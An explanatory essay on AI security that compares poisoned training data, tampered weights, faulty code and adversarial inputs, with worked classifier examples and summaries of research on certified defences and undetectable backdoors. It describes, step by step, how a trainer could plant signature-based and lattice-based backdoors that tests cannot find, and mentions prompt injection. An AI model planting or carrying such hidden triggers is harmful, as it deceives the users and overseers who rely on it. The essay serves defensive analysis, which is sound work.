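# Securing AI Algorithms and Securing Their Data: Where the Security Burden Lies

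## The claim, and the parts of an AI system it compares

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A programmer collects the examples, and a learning algorithm uses them to set the numbers, called weights, that determine how the finished program, called a model, answers. A spam filter of this kind learns from emails that people have marked as spam or harmless. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from text that its developers have gathered from across the internet. An attacker can try to make such a system misbehave by altering the examples, the code that carries out the learning, or the weights. They can also leave all of these unchanged and manipulate what the model reads once it is in use.

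Researchers call the study of such interference adversarial machine learning. Officials and policy analysts who write about it often believe that the algorithms are already fairly well secured and that tampering with data is the main danger. An agency that believes this will spend its money on checking datasets and tracing where they came from, and will have less left for guarding model files or auditing software.

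### The claim in its holders' words

An early version of the claim appears in *The Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Artificial Intelligence* (August 28, 2017), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post by Christopher Zheng, then an intern at the American think tank. Zheng reasoned that machine-learning algorithms depend on data for their accuracy, and so "the primary method for compromising AI so far has been through data manipulation." The claim covers only attacks up to 2017, and Zheng gave no count of incidents to support the word "primary". Zheng was less worried about code, writing that most companies already had "rigorous procedures for testing and fixing vulnerabilities", though flaws "will inherently exist in ML code" and engineers needed to get better at catching them before release. The post's proposed remedy was encryption across an organisation's whole network, which IBM had just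 built into a new mainframe. Encryption helps against an intruder who wants to alter stored records, but not against an example that was false when it was first published.

Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, put it more bluntly in 2024: "It really is all about the data." The remark, from a conference talk covered in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, was about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Swanson called that "fixable" because the Army could train a language model on verified military data inside a secure network and keep the open internet out. Swanson was more worried about the systems that will inform battlefield decisions, and for those listed "bad data or bad algorithms or poison data or trojans" together.

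*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the reasoning that the slogan lacks. According to the agencies, a model's decision logic comes from its data, so anyone able to tamper with the data can also change how the model decides. They add that nobody can simply assume a web-scale dataset is clean. The agencies did not rank data above code or weights. They were extending earlier joint guidance on deploying AI systems and chose data as their subject, which partly explains the emphasis on it.

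*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), an April memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, is a more recent and the fullest statement of the claim. It describes an AI system as a building with data on the ground floor, the algorithm above it and the application at the top. Hershkovitz writes that the ground floor is "where most poisoning occurs" and that an attacker there does not need to break into the system's code or network. Whether "most" is accurate depends on what counts as data poisoning, which the memorandum treats inconsistently. Its summary includes tampering with models that someone else has already trained. Its description of the building places a model's weights with the algorithm, where Hershkovitz warns that distortions can change a system's behaviour "even when the underlying data appears clean." A doctored model that an agency downloads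 from a public site would therefore be data poisoning according to the summary, but an attack on the algorithm according to the description of the building.

The concern extends beyond the West. Lan (2025), in *Fact Check*, reported that China's Ministry of State Security had publicly warned about AI, naming data poisoning among the risks. The concern also persists. In November 2026, Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, discussed the prospect of "data corruption as a military strategy".

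### The rival view

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that attacks on AI exploit the way the algorithms learn and "are not bugs in code that can be fixed". Ordinary cyberattacks, by contrast, exploit somebody's mistake, such as a programmer leaving out a check or a user choosing a bad password.

The argument is that a learning algorithm extracts patterns that work well on inputs resembling its training data but can fail on inputs an attacker has altered. An algorithm trained on thousands of photographs of stop signs, for example, learns patterns such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters. An attacker can stick a few pieces of tape on a real sign where they disrupt these patterns, so that a self-driving car's model reports a green light. A finite training set cannot cover the unlimited number of possible alterations.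 The attack does not change the training data, the code or the weights. With neural networks, engineers also cannot directly see which patterns a model relies on, so they cannot easily tell an attack from an ordinary error.

The two camps' views partly overlap. In the same report, Comiter called dependence on data "a main channel to corrupt a machine learning model" and described attackers who poison the dataset, interfere with the learning process, or swap the model file for another. The camps disagree about how much danger would remain if a developer's training data were perfectly clean. People who think data tampering is the main danger should expect most of the danger to be gone, while on the Belfer Center account the tape on the stop sign would be as effective an attack as before.

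An obvious reply is that the camera's picture of the taped sign is also data. The subtitle of the NSA guidance refers to data used to "Train & Operate" AI systems, and an input is data used in operation. But if "data" is defined that broadly, both camps can describe the taped sign in their own terms, and the example doesn't help decide between them. The terms therefore need to be defined before the evidence can settle much.

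### The argument, step by step

None of these authors lays out the whole case, but their statements fit together into one:

1. The learning algorithms are public and standard, and ordinary software security protects the code that runs them.
2. The data come from outside, in quantities that nobody can inspect in full.
3. A model takes its decision logic from the data.
4. Therefore protective effort should go to the data first.

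It is hard to dispute that models take their logic from data, since this is close to a definition of machine learning. The point about the quantity of data is also sound. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. Reading that much text at a thousand tokens per second would take about 350 years.

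Models can also come from outside, since many developers build on ones that other organisations have trained. In *AI Security Policy*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) points out that using a model means trusting its provider, and that even a model running on one's own machine may behave maliciously if an untrusted third party trained it. An organisation that downloads its model gets the weights from outside, just as it would a web page, and the weights are harder to read. Security specialists call all the outside datasets, models and software from which an AI system is built its supply chain.

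The premise about algorithms is the weakest. Many people have examined a public procedure, which is good, but they include attackers. Methods for securing ordinary software exist, but AI developers may not have applied them to their code. *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI systems as "just as likely" as other code to contain the usual software vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues agree that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain.

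Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs another one, that an hour or a dollar spent on data gives more protection than the same hour or dollar spent elsewhere. A model's dependence on data makes the data worth attacking, but not necessarily easy to attack. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The premise about decision logic also works against the argument, because the logic is in the weights once training is over, and an attacker who can write to the weights no longer needs the data.

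### What "algorithm" and "data" can mean

*From Data to Victory* (2026), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, defines an algorithm as "a precise set of instructions that takes inputs and produces outputs." Three parts of an AI system fit that definition.

The word "algorithm" can refer to three parts of an AI system. The first is the learning algorithm in the strict sense, the mathematical procedure that turns training data into a model. For neural networks this is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss function, a measure of error on the training examples. The second is the code that implements the procedure, and the libraries it calls. The third is the trained model, which also takes inputs and produces outputs. Vassilev and colleagues say they use "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably. The battlefield "algorithms"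 in Swanson's talk, which Breaking Defense covered, would also be trained models.

Whether "the algorithm is secure" is true depends heavily on which of these the speaker means. In the strict sense, the algorithm is a mathematical procedure such as gradient descent, which no intruder can tamper with. The statement is then nearly true by default but almost uninformative, because the models the procedure produces may still be easy to fool. If the speaker means the code, an audit could confirm or refute the statement. If the speaker means the weights, the answer depends on who can write to a file or to a computer's memory.

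"Data" covers both training data and run-time input. Training data are the examples used to set the model's weights, including those used in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job. Run-time input is anything the finished model processes in use, such as an image, a user's prompt, a document it retrieves, or the result of a tool it has called. A bad training example can affect the answers that every later user gets, while a bad input normally affects only the answer to that input. This distinction is less clear in systems that keep learning from their users, because an input may later become training data.

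A carefully written conventional program keeps instructions and data separate, but in a language model, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, "data and instructions are not provided in separate channels". Both arrive as text, so a sentence in a retrieved document is run-time input that may also direct what the system does next.

### The basic attacks, on a classifier with two weights

A very small model makes the attacks easier to tell apart. Each input is a pair of numbers, which the model classifies as positive or negative. Its learning algorithm averages the positive training examples, averages the negative ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting pair of numbers is the model's weights. To classify an input (x₁, x₂), the model uses its weights (w₁, w₂) to compute the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and reports the score's sign.

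Suppose the positive examples are (3, 1) and (1, 1), which average (2, 1), and the two negative examples are both (0, 2). The weights are then (2, −1). The input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the model classifies it as positive. An attacker wants the model to classify it as negative.

The attacker can change the input. Lowering its first number from 1 to 0.4 gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a sound model gets it wrong. This altered input is one, and so is the taped stop sign. How hard it is to find one depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker, who can see the weights, can solve 2x₁ − 1 < 0 and find that any first number below 0.5 works. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's answers, has to try values until the answer flips, which takes a handful of queries here.

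The attacker can instead change the finished model. Replacing the first weight with 0 leaves (0, −1), and the unchanged input (1, 1) now scores −1. This is model tampering, which NIST includes under "model poisoning". A computer stores each weight as a string of binary digits, so the smallest tampering is a bit flip, which changes one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Here, adding the single example (−4, 1) with the label "positive" is enough. The three positive examples now average (0, 1), and subtracting (0, 2) gives weights of (0, −1). The code ran as its author intended. A fault in the code could have the same effect, for instance if an intruder edited the averaging routine so that it always returned 0 for the first number.

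| What the attacker changes | Resulting weights | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The run-time input | (2, −1) | (0.4, 1) | −0.2 |
| One weight in the finished model | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| The training data, by one example | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| The averaging code | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 |

The bottom three rows show the same model. An engineer who receives only the weights (0, −1) cannot tell whether somebody overwrote a number, added a training example or edited the code, because the weights don't record it. Whether the fault lies "in the data" or "in the model" depends on who wrote what and when. This makes the line between the two very hard to draw, so a tally of attacks on data against attacks on models depends heavily on how the person counting classifies each attack.

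Poisoning can also be much harder to detect. Suppose every input has a third number, which is 0 in all the honest examples, and the attacker adds a single negative example, (0, 2, 9). The negative examples now average (0, 2, 3), and the weights become (2, −1, −3). Any input whose third number is 0 gets the same score as before, so testing on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal the problem. But (1, 1, 1) scores 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. The model has a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. To use this backdoor, the attacker must alter both the training data and the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, which is a particular risk when a company outsources its training.

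Prompt injection, a basic attack on language models, has no counterpart in the small classifier, whose inputs are only numbers to multiply. The attacker puts text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although its operator did not intend it as one. The attacker may type the text directly or leave it on a web page for an AI assistant to read on somebody else's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old technique of entering database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname.

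### Four questions for comparing the parts

The security burden of a part is the effort needed to protect it. We can compare this burden across data, code, weights and inputs by asking who can reach each part, how much of it they must change to do harm, whether anyone can detect the change, and what defence costs and who pays for it.

The access an attacker needs varies widely. Anyone who can hold up a sign to a camera can attempt an adversarial example. Overwriting a weight requires write access to a file or to memory, and editing the training code requires access to a code repository or to a library the code uses. Poisoning requires a way to alter the dataset, which may mean breaking into a private hospital archive or, for text scraped from the web, editing a page.

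An attacker faces a trade-off between adding fewer examples and avoiding detection. The poisoned example (−4, 1) is easy to detect because every honest example has a first number between 0 and 3, so a simple range check would reject it. A more patient attacker could instead add three copies of (0, 1), all labelled positive. The positive examples then average (0.8, 1), the weights become (0.8, −1), and (1, 1) scores −0.2. This attack takes two more examples, but both numbers in each are within the honest range.

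The amount of honest data also matters. With 2,000 honest positive examples averaging (2, 1), a single poisoned example whose second number is 1 would need a first number below −1,999 to turn (1, 1) negative. Honest data dilute the poison, at least when the learning algorithm is a plain average. Experiments, rather than arithmetic on two weights, are needed to find out whether large neural networks dilute it in the same way.

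Detection depends on what the defender has kept. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, will expose the overwritten weight if someone took the hash when training ended. It won't expose the poisoned example, because the poison was already in the model by then. Rerunning the training with a trusted copy of the code and comparing the results would catch the edited averaging routine, but would also miss the poison if the poisoned example is still in the stored dataset. To find that example, somebody has to look at the data. An adversarial example evades all these checks because it leaves the integrity of the data, code and weights intact, meaning that nobody has changed them without authority. A defender can only catch it as it arrives.

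Different people do the work of securing each part of an AI system. A model's publisher can fingerprint the model file once for everybody, with almost no effort. Whoever assembles a dataset has to inspect it, which takes more work the more data there are, while much of the harm from bad data falls on users who will never see the dataset. Whoever operates the model has to keep defending it against hostile inputs. The strongest such defence is a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the answer. For the small classifier, if an attacker can shift each number in (1, 1) by at most e, the score of 1 can fall by at most 2e + e, so the answer stays positive as long as e is below one third. However, the proof takes the weights as given. With the tampered weights (0, −1), the same arithmetic certifies the wrong answer for any shift smaller than 1.

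## What mathematical theory says can and cannot be secured

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. But it holds only under its assumptions, and real AI systems often violate them. Theorists have proved results about training data, run-time inputs and weights, and we can use these as a first check on the idea that an AI system's data are weaker than its algorithms.

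### How much bad training data a learner can survive

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed one of the standard mathematical models of learning in 1984 and added an adversary to it a year later. In that version, a learning algorithm receives examples one at a time. Most are genuine, but with a fixed probability the adversary supplies any example it likes instead. The adversary knows the correct rule, has unlimited computing power and can see the algorithm's internal state.

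Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error below e if the adversary controls a fraction e/(1 + e) or more of the examples. That fraction is about 0.99% for a target error of 1% and about 9.1% for a target of 10%. The limit holds no matter how many examples the learner gets or how long it computes.

In the proof, an adversary makes two different situations look identical to the learner. Take two rules that disagree only about two rare inputs, u and w. Under rule A, u is positive and w is negative, and under rule B it is the other way round. Suppose rule A is correct and u makes up 1% of the honest positive examples. Whenever the adversary can supply a positive example, it supplies w, falsely labelled. If it supplies one example in 101, a typical batch of 101 positive examples contains one honest u, one false w and 99 inputs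 on which the rules agree. Now suppose rule B is correct, w makes up 1% of the honest positive examples, and the adversary supplies u. The batch again contains one u, one w and 99 others. The adversary does the same with the negative examples. The learner has to guess between the rules, and a wrong guess means an error of 1%, which misses the target.

Adding honest data reduced the effect of the poisoned examples in the two-weight classifier because the attacker added a fixed number of them. Here the adversary's share stays the same as the dataset grows, so more data don't help. Accidental errors are much less harmful than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that a learner can still learn some kinds of rule when random errors flip almost half the labels.

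This limit applies to models that always give the same answer to the same input. A model that tossed a coin on u and w would be wrong about them only half the time, whichever rule was correct. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised models can halve the best guaranteed error in general, using a reasonable number of examples. If the adversary controls 0.99% of the data, the best guaranteed error falls from 1% to 0.5%. For a target error of 1%, the share of adversary-controlled data that a learner can tolerate rises to about 1.96%. Earlier work had proved that no learner can do better. Blanc also found that randomisation is needed only when individual inputs recur often in the data, as u and w do.

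These percentages concern average error, so the theorem doesn't show that a smaller share of poison is harmless. An attacker who plants a backdoor isn't trying to raise average error, and a trigger that never occurs in honest inputs adds nothing to it. In a training text of 11 trillion tokens, the size that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a large language model, 0.99% is about 109 billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant. But a backdoor may not need that much, and only experiments can show how little is enough.

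### Voting among models trained on separate data

A defender can also seek a guarantee about each answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into groups that share no examples, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group using only that example's content. For images, the formula divides the sum of the pixel values by the number of groups and uses the remainder.

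Inserting or deleting one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 35 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". If an attacker turns ten "cat" votes into "dog" votes, "cat" still wins, 25 to 24. An eleventh switched vote would reverse the result. Ten inserted or deleted examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different group. The answer in this case is therefore secure against five alterations.

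*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that Levine and Feizi's guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not work on models trained without poison.

Levine and Feizi tested their method on three standard image collections: MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions for which they could still guarantee correct answers on half of the test images.

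| Collection | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

With more groups, an attacker must change more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model learned from about 200 photographs, and both the accuracy and the guarantee got worse. Even the better CIFAR-10 result covers nine changes in 50,000 examples, or 0.018%.

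Training was fairly quick because each model sees so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. The operator then has to run all 50 or 3,000 models for every answer. The loss of accuracy is a bigger drawback, but it is much smaller if the defender can trust part of the data. When an attacker could change the labels but not the photographs, Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 models reached 90.9% accuracy and tolerated 25 changed labels. With 1,000 models, they tolerated 392 changed labels at 89.0% accuracy.

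A defence much better than voting may not exist. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 1,000, that is on the order of 50. Voting with the most efficient learner comes within a constant factor of this limit. If the conjecture is true, a system that needs nearly all of its data to work well can tolerate almost no poison. This is a problem for large language models, because to use voting their developers would have to train 50 models on 2% of the text each.

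The guarantee also depends on someone knowing roughly how many examples an attacker could have tampered with. The vote of 35 to 14 proves that the answer would have been the same if any ten examples had been removed. If the attacker planted 500, the models may vote for a wrong answer by a wide margin.

### Why many tiny changes to an input add up

To attack the two-weight classifier, the attacker had to lower a number from 1 to below 0.5, which is a large change. An image contains thousands of numbers, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

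A linear model with d weights computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d. Suppose the attacker may change each input number by at most e and wants to lower the score. Where a weight is positive they subtract e, and where it is negative they add e. Each change lowers the score by e times the absolute size of that weight, so together they lower it by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

No other permitted change does more. For the weights (2, −1) this gives 3e, the figure behind the small certificate in the previous section.

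Suppose a model scores a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, using 10,000 weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01. The weights' absolute values add up to 100. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, which a viewer would hardly notice, the score moves by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

Whether a shift of 1 matters depends on how large scores usually are. If the pixels of ordinary images varied independently by about 0.25, ordinary scores would also vary by only about 0.25, and the attack would flip almost every answer. Real pixels are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. But the effect of a chosen change grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number. A model can therefore classify noisy photographs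 reliably and still misclassify one with a chosen change too small for anyone to see.

The derivation does not depend on where the weights came from, so cleaning the training data does not remove the problem. Training could make the weights smaller, but then genuine evidence would also move the score less.

For a linear model, the defender can calculate the exact safety margin by dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights. A deep network often behaves much like a linear model close to a given input, which is why the attack also works on deep networks. But because a deep network passes its input through many layers, the defender doesn't have a single list of weights to add up.

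### Randomized smoothing and its radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a guarantee that works for any classifier, however complicated. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the input slightly, most of the noisy copies are ones the original input could also have produced, so the vote cannot change much.

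The guarantee takes the form of a radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives it as

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p_B is the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, while a vote of 60% to 40% gives 0.13.

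Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. A typical photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly over these, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes every value by one full step moves the image a distance of 1.5, which is outside the radius.

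Stickers are much further outside the guarantee's limit. Changing each colour value by 0.5 in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels moves the image a distance of 17. The tape on Comiter's stop sign would therefore get no protection, even though it covers little of the picture. The guarantee doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the attacker adds whole sentences instead of making small changes to numbers.

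Smoothing has other drawbacks. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that the procedure can decline to certify an input and that a certificate holds only with a probability chosen in advance. To be 99.9% sure that one answer wins at least 99.9% of the noisy copies, an operator has to run the model about 6,900 times for each input and get that answer every time. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.55, just enough to cover a one-step change in every colour value.

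### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

Protecting a finished file from changes is a much older problem, and cryptography largely solves it. A hash exposes an altered weights file because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A publisher can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The publisher has to keep the secret key safe, and users have to do the check, but both take little work compared with training a model.

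The signature check covers the file at the time of the check, but not the copy that a computer later holds in memory. A valid signature also doesn't show that the weights were sound when the publisher signed them.

Cryptographers have shown that tests for backdoors can fail no matter how well designed they are, so the publisher could test the model before signing it and still miss one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

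*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on examples it kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, for instance in the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

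A simple backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an input into, say, 100 groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each. It adds a circuit to the network that checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the secret choice. An ordinary input has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, so testing will not find one that does. The company can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, and the circuit then overrides the model's answer. However, anyone who reads the network can find the circuit and use the backdoor too.

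The full version replaces the checksum with digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to protect files:

1. The company creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. It builds the verification procedure and the public key into the model.
2. The model reads each application as three parts: a message, one digit for the answer the company wants, and a stretch of insignificant digits with room for a signature.
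3. If those digits contain a valid signature of the message and the wanted answer, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it answers as the original model would.
4. To get an application approved, the company sets the answer digit, signs the message and the digit with its secret key, and writes the signature into the insignificant digits.

The doctored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. A program is efficient if its running time grows only moderately as the keys get longer. The bank can therefore query the model as often as it likes without finding an input on which the two models disagree. Collecting other people's doctored applications doesn't help, since a signature for one application is not valid for another.

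If the bank inspects the weights, it may notice the verification circuit, which this construction does not hide, but it still couldn't work out a triggering input. Retraining may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that further gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

Another construction in the same paper stays undetected even when someone inspects all the weights. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method for training networks with a single hidden layer. For each of many features, the method draws a set of random weights g and a random offset b, then computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g·x means multiplying the matching numbers in g and the input x and adding up the results. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the features into a score.

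The attacker draws each random weight vector g from a doctored distribution, so that its product with one secret vector k is almost always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input x then shifts nearly every cosine by about half a turn. For example, a feature with g·x + b = 0.1 changes from cos(0.2π) = 0.81 to cos(1.2π) = −0.81. Because nearly all the features change sign, the score does too, and the model's answer flips.

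Telling the doctored random weights from genuine ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Even an inspector with every weight and every training example would have to solve such a problem to detect the tampering. In this attack, the company uses clean training data and the agreed training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers, which the usual contrast between securing data and securing algorithms leaves out.

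This version has a drawback for the attacker. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then use the backdoor on any input.

### How close these constructions come to real models

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the cosine backdoor needs special cryptographic tools. They built it with numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for numerical work. In statistical tests, they found no evidence of a difference between doctored and clean models, either in the weights or in behaviour. This shows that ordinary programmers could build the backdoor, but it doesn't prove that the result is undetectable, because they did not reproduce the link to lattice problems and a better test might detect it.

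Networks with one hidden layer are also far simpler than the ones most companies deploy. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case, planting backdoors in ordinary image classifiers that somebody else had trained. The researchers made a faint, structured change to a few columns of weights in the final layers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the network, while normal accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

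Choudhary and colleagues also proved that no efficient test can find the backdoor, assuming that sparse PCA, a well-studied statistical problem, is as hard as researchers believe. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, not with the original file. A defender who has the original's hash would notice the tampering immediately, and one who knows the original's accuracy might notice an 8-point drop. The proof matters most for buyers who have only the attacker's version.

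*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a result that is stronger in one respect, because even unlimited computing power would barely help the inspector. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer keeps a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. They could use it to make an image look very different to a person while barely changing the model's output.

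Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer's advantage is knowing one of these pairs. Because the trainer holds this secret outside the network, an inspector has almost nothing to find in the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that an outsider without the key to the 2022 cosine backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is undetectable under the lattice assumption, but its owner gains little over an ordinary attacker who manipulates inputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor can be undetectable in general networks that an inspector can examine in full. No theorem yet covers today's commercial large language models under realistic training.

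### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that adds noise to each input and averages the model's answers, much as in randomized smoothing. This cancels triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

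In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain that querying a malicious model only near the input is a mistake, because an attacker can corrupt the answers in the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without visibly lowering the model's average accuracy. The researchers instead query the model on distant, random inputs and work out the answer from the responses. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

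The method is easiest to follow when the true answer is a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input. Suppose they lie 4 and 5 units away in the same direction, and the model outputs 9 and 11. The output rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at the input itself should be 1, regardless of what the model would output there. Both outputs are probably correct, because the attacker can't have corrupted many points without spoiling the model's accuracy, and the defender picks points that look like ordinary inputs. Repeating the procedure and taking the median of the results limits the effect of occasional wrong outputs.

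Small errors grow in the process. If the model outputs 9.1 and 10.9, the result is 1.9 instead of 1. In the basic version, errors grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which would be severe for a photograph.

The more serious limitation is that the proofs cover only cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a few other simple forms, such as a shallow decision tree. The inputs must also follow a known distribution. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a small sample, but generally has to assume that the true answers have the simple form. As far as anyone knows, recognising a stop sign or answering a question in English fits none of these forms. The defence must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could train one instead.

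### Proving "unchanged" and proving "harmless"

Hashes and signatures work as well on a dataset as on a weights file, because both are long strings of digits. Once a trusted version of either exists, anyone can check with little computation that it has not changed. Data are harder to protect this way only when there is no fixed version, as with web pages that their owners keep editing.

Nobody can prove in general that a dataset or a model's weights are harmless. In Kearns and Li's construction, the same positive example is honest under rule A and poison under rule B. The two datasets look alike, so inspecting them can't reveal whether the example is honest or poison. For weights, the cryptographic constructions rule out a reliable test for the networks they cover. Defenders can prove narrower claims, such as that an answer would stay the same despite ten poisoned examples or a small change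 to the input, but they need to know the size of the attack in advance.

A buyer could instead verify the training process. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors discusses protocols in which a company proves mathematically that it ran the agreed code on the agreed data. Because tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor, the buyer would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only buyers who know how to train the model and are just renting computers, which excludes those who hire a company for its expertise.

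Theory gives one reason to think a backdoor is harder to hide if it enters through the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn this too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

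Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success rose together. When the secret was one that cryptographers consider hard to learn, both stayed at chance. This restriction does not apply to an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, as in the cryptographic backdoors. The best-hidden backdoors known in theory therefore do not come from poisoned labels, which contradicts the usual ranking.

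The result does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised around the secret. It also assumes the defender already has many triggering inputs and wants to reconstruct the rule behind them. In practice, defenders get such inputs from test attacks or incident investigations, and an attacker who rarely uses the trigger may leave them very few.

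## Experiments that tamper with training data

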